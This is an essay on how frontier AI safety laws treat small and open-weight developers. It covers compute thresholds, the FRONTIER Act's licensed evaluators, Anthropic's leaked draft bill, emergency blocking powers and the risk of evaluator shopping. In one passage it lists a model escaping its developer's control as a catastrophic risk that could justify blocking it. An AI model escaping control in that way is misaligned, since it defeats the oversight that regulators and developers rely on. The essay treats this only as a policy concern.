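Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a sixtyfold annual gain, which would shorten the wait to under seven months. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The objection matters for regulation because a threshold fails when the most efficient developer gets a dangerous ability below it, regardless of how much computation a wasteful developer could have saved. The sixfold figure is therefore more useful, though even a threefold gain would extend the wait only to about two years.

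A legislature would have to lower its compute threshold every year to keep covering the abilities that took 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year and computing prices stayed constant, the threshold would soon cover very small developers.

| December | Threshold for the same ability | Cost of such a run |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | $170 million |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $29 million |
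| 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $800,000 |

By 2028 the threshold would be below the compute used to train Kimi K2, and by 2029 a university department could cross it. This assumes that progress continues at the same rate and applies equally to every ability, which may not happen. If it does, no compute threshold can both spare small developers and cover a given danger for more than a few years. Sacks is right that startups will eventually train models with 10^25 operations. But by then such a model may be able to do what a 10^26 model could do in 2026, so a small company's model won't necessarily be safe.

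The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing, because chips improve and companies spend more. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, a little more than two years after GPT-4's release, or about one a month. Reaching even 103 by the end of 2028 would require almost two a month from then on.

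The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check now. Outsiders have to estimate the computation used to train most closed models, and if they overestimated it for several Claude models, their counts are too high. Fewer companies than models are affected, since the leading developers each release several models a year.

The same threshold can therefore cover too many models and too few dangerous ones, and raising or lowering it fixes only one of those problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. Officials would have to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet algorithmic advances are a reason to lower the thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, with advice from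 the state's technology department, whose first report is due by 1 January 2027. The governor's office set out next steps for mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and the department's advice will matter more if the state adopts them.

### Alternatives to a fixed line

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law, lists California's aims for a better definition. Three of them are that developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, that the test is simple, and that outsiders can check the answer. Training computation does well on the first aim and fairly well on the second, but after Kaplan's disclosure it is hard to argue that it meets the third.

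| Test | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line alone | A startup with a large but unremarkable model | An efficient, dangerous model below the line |
| Compute line and revenue | A large company with a large but harmless model | A rich laboratory with no sales; any model below the line |
| The company's AI spending alone | A carmaker or retailer that spends heavily on its own systems | A cheap developer of a dangerous model |
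| Measured ability | A model that does well on tests but couldn't help with a real attack | A model whose abilities the testers fail to find |
| Line relative to the largest training run | Few small developers | Last year's dangerous models, once the largest run has grown |
| Line that falls with efficiency | Universities and small startups within a few years | Models that improve faster than the line falls |

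Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025. They suggested covering companies that spend above a threshold, such as $1 billion a year, on AI research and development. Some of the worst risks arise before a company releases a model, for example when someone steals the model's weights or the company uses an unsafe model internally. A duty on the company covers those risks regardless of how much computation each model's training took. Accountants can check spending more easily than outsiders can check a training run, at least for companies with audited accounts in the same country.

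A spending test alone would cover Tesla for its driving software, so the test would need to define which kind of AI it covers. It would also miss efficient developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that renting chips for the final training run of its V3 model would cost $5.6 million. Its total spending was much higher, but a U.S. or EU regulator would have trouble finding out how much.

A spending test can also discourage safety work, depending on what it counts. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation toward its thresholds, so a company with $995 million in counted spending could become "large" by buying $5 million of safety tests. The old weight limit on light-sport aircraft similarly discouraged adding safety equipment. Congress could exclude security and evaluation spending from the count.

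A test of ability comes closest to measuring the danger itself, and Anthropic's proposal says that governments may eventually need one, but choosing what to measure is difficult. Pachocki favors pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, with lower numbers being better. Kaplan's figures show that this measure can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model 0.902, so a limit at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, 149 against 137, because of reinforcement learning. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

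An index of finished models' abilities would have ranked those two correctly. Its results could still be disputed, since scores depend on how testers set up the model, and Anthropic tested its own models under better conditions than OpenAI's. Developers also can't know the result before training, and someone has to pay for the tests that show whether a model is covered. If a first test costs $200,000 and 300 developers have to take it, they spend $60 million to find perhaps ten dangerous models. Testing only models trained with more than 10^25 operations might reduce the number of developers to 30 and the bill to $6 million, but it would miss any dangerous model below that threshold. It is better to use a compute threshold to choose which models to test than to decide which ones the rules cover. If the threshold were set too low, a startup would then have to take a test, but it would be free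 of the remaining duties if it passed.

The threshold could instead follow the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would capture a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. This would almost automatically confine the law to leading developers. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when another company trains a bigger one. The threshold would also depend on how much compute the largest run used, which only the leading developer knows.

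Phasing in duties makes each of these mistakes less serious. The FRONTIER Act does this with three tiers, which also weaken the incentive to stay just below a single threshold. A startup that wrongly falls into the lowest tier has to publish a report, but the bill's licensed evaluators examine only the very large developers. Phasing does not help with models that the lowest tier misses.

### What the exemptions for small carmakers suggest

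A revenue exemption doesn't limit harm the way the cap of 325 replica cars a year does. The closest equivalent for AI would be a cap on the number of users of a model that runs on the developer's own servers. A startup could have light duties while it served up to, say, 10,000 customers, and take on more duties as it grew. The cap would need an exception for models with abilities so dangerous that one malicious customer could do serious harm. It couldn't work for open-weight models, because nobody controls the number of copies.

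Replica makers also keep the duty to recall defective cars. Similarly, SB 53 still requires developers with little revenue to report serious incidents if they have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Below that threshold, the law only encourages such reports. Mandatory reporting costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, so California could extend it to smaller models without much harm to startups. The reports would also give the state its first evidence of how often models below the threshold cause serious trouble.

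Revenue is therefore a sensible way to decide which developers must write long safety plans, because it tracks who can afford them. But it is a poor guide to which models should be checked for whether they could help someone make biological weapons. A legislature needs some measure of capability for that, with a training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations or lower to decide which models are worth testing.

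## How evaluation and licensing rules treat small and open developers

Thresholds determine which developers a safety rule covers. The burden on those developers depends on who runs the tests, who pays for them, and whether anyone can delay a release. Laws and proposals for frontier AI draw on four designs.

| Design | Who pays | Who can delay a release | Main fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their own tests | The developer | Only the developer | Running the tests and writing the report |
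| Mandatory outside evaluation | Usually the developer | The evaluator, if the law requires its report before release | The evaluator's fee and staff time |
| Licensing of evaluators | Evaluators, who pass the cost on | Nobody directly, though a shortage of evaluators can cause delays | The evaluator's application and record-keeping |
| Permission before release | The developer | The government | The tests, plus salaries and rent during the wait |

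A startup that only has to publish its own test results can release its model the day it finishes testing. Requiring outside evaluation adds a fixed fee. Licensing evaluators tends to reduce their number and raise their prices, but customers may trust licensed evaluators more.

Requiring permission before release adds the cost of waiting. A startup that spends $3 million a month and waits 90 days to release its first model loses $9 million with nothing to sell, while an incumbent can keep selling its previous model. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, competitors will be able to match the startup's model with about 36% less computation by the time it comes out.

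A power to block models is milder than a licensing requirement, because the developer can release a model unless the government acts. None of the main federal proposals of 2026 is known to make every developer wait for permission. An earlier White House draft of the June executive order came closer by proposing 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

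### The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators

The FRONTIER Act combines the first three designs and adds duties as developers grow. The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires anyone who trains a frontier model to publish a report on it by the time the model is released. A large developer must also hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Only a very large developer must retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether the framework is good enough.

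The smallest "large" developer could afford a $1 million audit, even though its revenue could average about $17 million a year and the audit would take 6% of that. To qualify as large, it would also have to spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add only 0.3% to that spending.

Large developers must also register each year and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete registration, so the requirement differs from licensing.

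To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It then gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO has another seven days to judge them. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO can't stop a release itself, and the developer doesn't have to wait for its report.

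The IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree, because the bill doesn't explain how to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic.

The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO, though presumably the developer that retains it does. There may be too few IVOs. The duty to retain one starts a year after the department licenses the first IVO that can take a client, even if that IVO can take only one. The other developers would then have to compete for its time or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. A shortage would affect companies averaging well over $1 billion in annual revenue, not startups.

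### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic proposed in June that covered developers use at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would examine the developer's best models and unredacted risk report, then publish a review stating where it disagreed. Anthropic also raised licensing evaluators as an idea to explore, and suggested that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

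In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would require outside evaluation every 180 days and include a $500 million revenue test alongside the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

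The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model by showing that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but Nathan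 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft bill contained "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later promised to revise the draft so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He defended the court test as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

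Self-certified evaluators would be cheap for small developers to hire. But a startup needs an evaluation that its customers believe, and they would put little trust in one from an evaluator known for being lenient.

### The White House review and the Senate draft

Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The government stores the models in high-security environments and logs who uses them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

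The government does the testing, so the program could be cheap for small developers, but they may struggle to find out how it works. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". The White House briefed invited companies in August and has no plans to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join.

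Staying out may also become harder. Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary program can become an expected standard once most of the industry joins, and that trusted partners could gain an advantage from early access. If officials favored some companies, competitors would have trouble proving it because they can't see the threshold or the test.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a September article that drew on Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. They would also have a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. At the time, the negotiators hadn't agreed on who would test the models and hadn't published the bill's text.

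A duty of care doesn't set a fixed checklist, but courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. A small developer could then have to match safety practices that only the largest companies can afford. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies whose models the bill would cover, so small developers would face this problem only if Congress extended the duty to them.

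### Who chooses the evaluator

European carmakers could choose who approved their cars, and Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work on the 737 MAX. Both cases are reasons not to let an AI developer choose the organization that evaluates it.

The FRONTIER Act would allow this. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and sees competition between IVOs as one of its strengths. Developers would avoid slow, incompetent or expensive IVOs, and the Commerce Department would revoke the licenses of those that did biased or shoddy work.

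That threat works only if the department is likely to notice. Suppose leniency wins an IVO a contract worth $10 million in profit but carries a 2% chance of losing a license worth $100 million. The expected loss is only $2 million, so leniency is profitable. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves willful misconduct. Few small evaluators would risk taking the work without that protection, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

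Anthropic called the problem "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested three remedies. An agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. It could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high, so that an evaluator couldn't win work by being lenient. Developers could also pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. The October draft left the choice of evaluator to the developer.

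Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar combination in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

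The experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the other changes. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about catastrophic risk. Still, the FRONTIER Act already lets officials order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, so Congress would only need to add random assignment and a common fund.

A common fund could also ease the burden on smaller developers if each company contributed in proportion to its revenue. If evaluations cost $60 million a year, ten developers splitting the bill equally would pay $6 million each. Under a revenue-based split, a developer with half of the group's revenue would pay $30 million and one with 1% would pay $600,000.

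Random assignment has drawbacks too. An evaluator that is good at biological tests may know little about cyberattacks, and each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and earn access to its secrets. If only three evaluators exist, they will soon know every developer well. So it makes sense to keep an evaluator for a year or two before rotating it.

### The power to block a model

Car and aviation regulators showed little bias against small firms, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that officials can use vague powers against a company they dislike. Any power to block AI models therefore needs clear limits.

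| Proposal | Who decides | How long a block lasts | When a court is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | After the first order becomes final, except for constitutional claims |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, or a court at its request | Not specified | Quick review, or approval before most blocks |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court | Initially 45 days | Before the block |
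| Senate draft | The government | Not public | If the developer challenges the decision |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can apply to any frontier developer, however small. The developer can ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the department must prove its case, but the developer normally can't challenge the first order in court. The first two orders together can keep a model off the market for 135 days. A startup with one product, $10 million in the bank and costs of $3 million a month would run out of money after about 100 days, while a company with ten products might be barely affected.

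Anthropic's October draft would protect the startup by making the government go to court before forcing it to take down its model. But Mowshowitz argues that a dangerous model should come down immediately and be argued over afterward, because some AI mistakes may be irreversible. Cimino had compared the court test to the handling of urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz pointed out that officials in those cases can get a court order without notifying the company.

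A quick court hearing after an emergency order would address both concerns. If a judge had to review the order within ten days, the startup would lose about $1 million before it had a chance to get its product back. Ordinary lawsuits are too slow. Anthropic, for example, waited about five months for a judge to strike down one of the Pentagon's designations.

In June, Anthropic also suggested a consistent-treatment clause, which would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. A developer could then challenge an order by pointing to a similar model that the agency had left alone. This works only if developers can see how the agency treated others, which a classified test prevents. The FRONTIER Act requires the department to publish its final orders, with redactions, but it has no consistent-treatment clause.

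The bill bars federal officials from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. That would block some improvised measures, but an official could get around the ban by citing a different reason, as the Pentagon did.

A developer of any size could be fined up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act for violating an emergency order. Anthropic's June framework would scale civil penalties with a company's global revenue, which is fairer to small developers.

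### Evaluations that count in more than one country

The FRONTIER Act largely regulates access to the US market, since it covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". A developer that moved abroad would still be covered unless it stopped selling to Americans.

Market-access rules can multiply fixed costs. If the United States, the EU and Britain each required a separate $2 million evaluation, a developer selling in all three would pay $6 million. If all three accepted the same evaluation, the developer would save $4 million, which matters far more to a small company than to Google.

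Mutual recognition went wrong in European car approval because every country had to accept the decisions of the most lenient authority. Governments could avoid this by accepting one another's test results while making their own decisions and keeping the right to repeat a test. The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplication within the United States by displacing state evaluation rules such as Illinois's, but it doesn't provide for accepting foreign evaluations.

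Secrecy makes test results hard to share, because European officials can't rely on a classified American test if they don't know what it measured. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency.

### Open-weight releases

The case for stricter testing of open-weight models is that their developers can't recall them or rely on their safeguards. Evaluators should therefore test these models with their safeguards removed and after further training on dangerous material, because attackers can do both.

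The case for exempting open models is that the developer may be a university group with no revenue and can't control what strangers do to their copies. Small companies also build products on these models, and outside researchers can study them more closely than closed ones. Attackers may be able to download an equally capable Chinese model anyway.

A developer's lack of revenue is a reason for someone else to pay for the test, which should still take place. The argument about Chinese models is stronger, but it doesn't apply to a model more dangerous than any already available. So a test before release should measure how much danger the model adds.

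Public funding for these tests needn't be expensive. If a first test costs $200,000 and 20 new open-weight models need one each year, the total is $4 million a year. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to King.

The EU exempts many free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption ends at the AI Act's upper tier. American proposals pay less attention to the difference:

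- **The FRONTIER Act** has no exemption for open weights. A developer that already sells access to a frontier model must publish a new report if it releases the weights and the change calls for a new risk assessment. But only large developers must have a framework for assessing risk, so a small one might have little to report.
- **Anthropic's June framework** doesn't mention open weights in its list of developers' duties. One of its remedies, restricting access to a model already in use, would barely work on them.
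- **Anthropic's October draft** counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A court might therefore treat a startup that adapts a large Llama model as a frontier developer, the same problem that the FRONTIER Act has at 10^26.
- **The June executive order** disclaims any power to require permission for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, which protects open developers.
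- **The Senate draft** would let the government stop a release. For open weights, that power is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also apply to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A company that had downloaded the weights earlier and worked on its own could probably continue using them. To stop it, the government would have to name that company in a separate order, which it could do only if the company was itself a frontier developer.

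### What carries over from aircraft certification

Amodei wants AI regulation modeled on the FAA, and parts of the aviation system besides its single approval for a whole design would suit AI. An AI agency could add tests for new abilities, much as the FAA writes special conditions for novel features. Congress could also create a separate body to investigate AI accidents, as the NTSB does for crashes. No US agency does this for AI, and such a body would cost developers nothing until an accident happened.

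Aviation's safety standards are harder to copy for AI. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing should meet in service, and must show that it can withstand one and a half times that load. Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable safety margin for a language model. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if testers don't find one, they may have asked the wrong questions.

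The FAA also licenses pilots, so when it certifies an aircraft type, it can assume a trained person will be at the controls. Almost anyone can use an AI model, including people who want to cause harm.

Small developers have most reason to fear slow certification. The FAA can take years to approve a new aircraft design, which can then sell for decades, but an AI model may be out of date within a year. If AI approval took as long, a startup might not survive the wait, and its model would be obsolete by the end of it. If Congress requires an evaluation before release, it could set a deadline of, say, 30 days, after which the developer could release the model unless the government had obtained an order to stop it. The government would need to be especially sure of meeting that deadline for an open-weight model, because it couldn't recall the copies after release.
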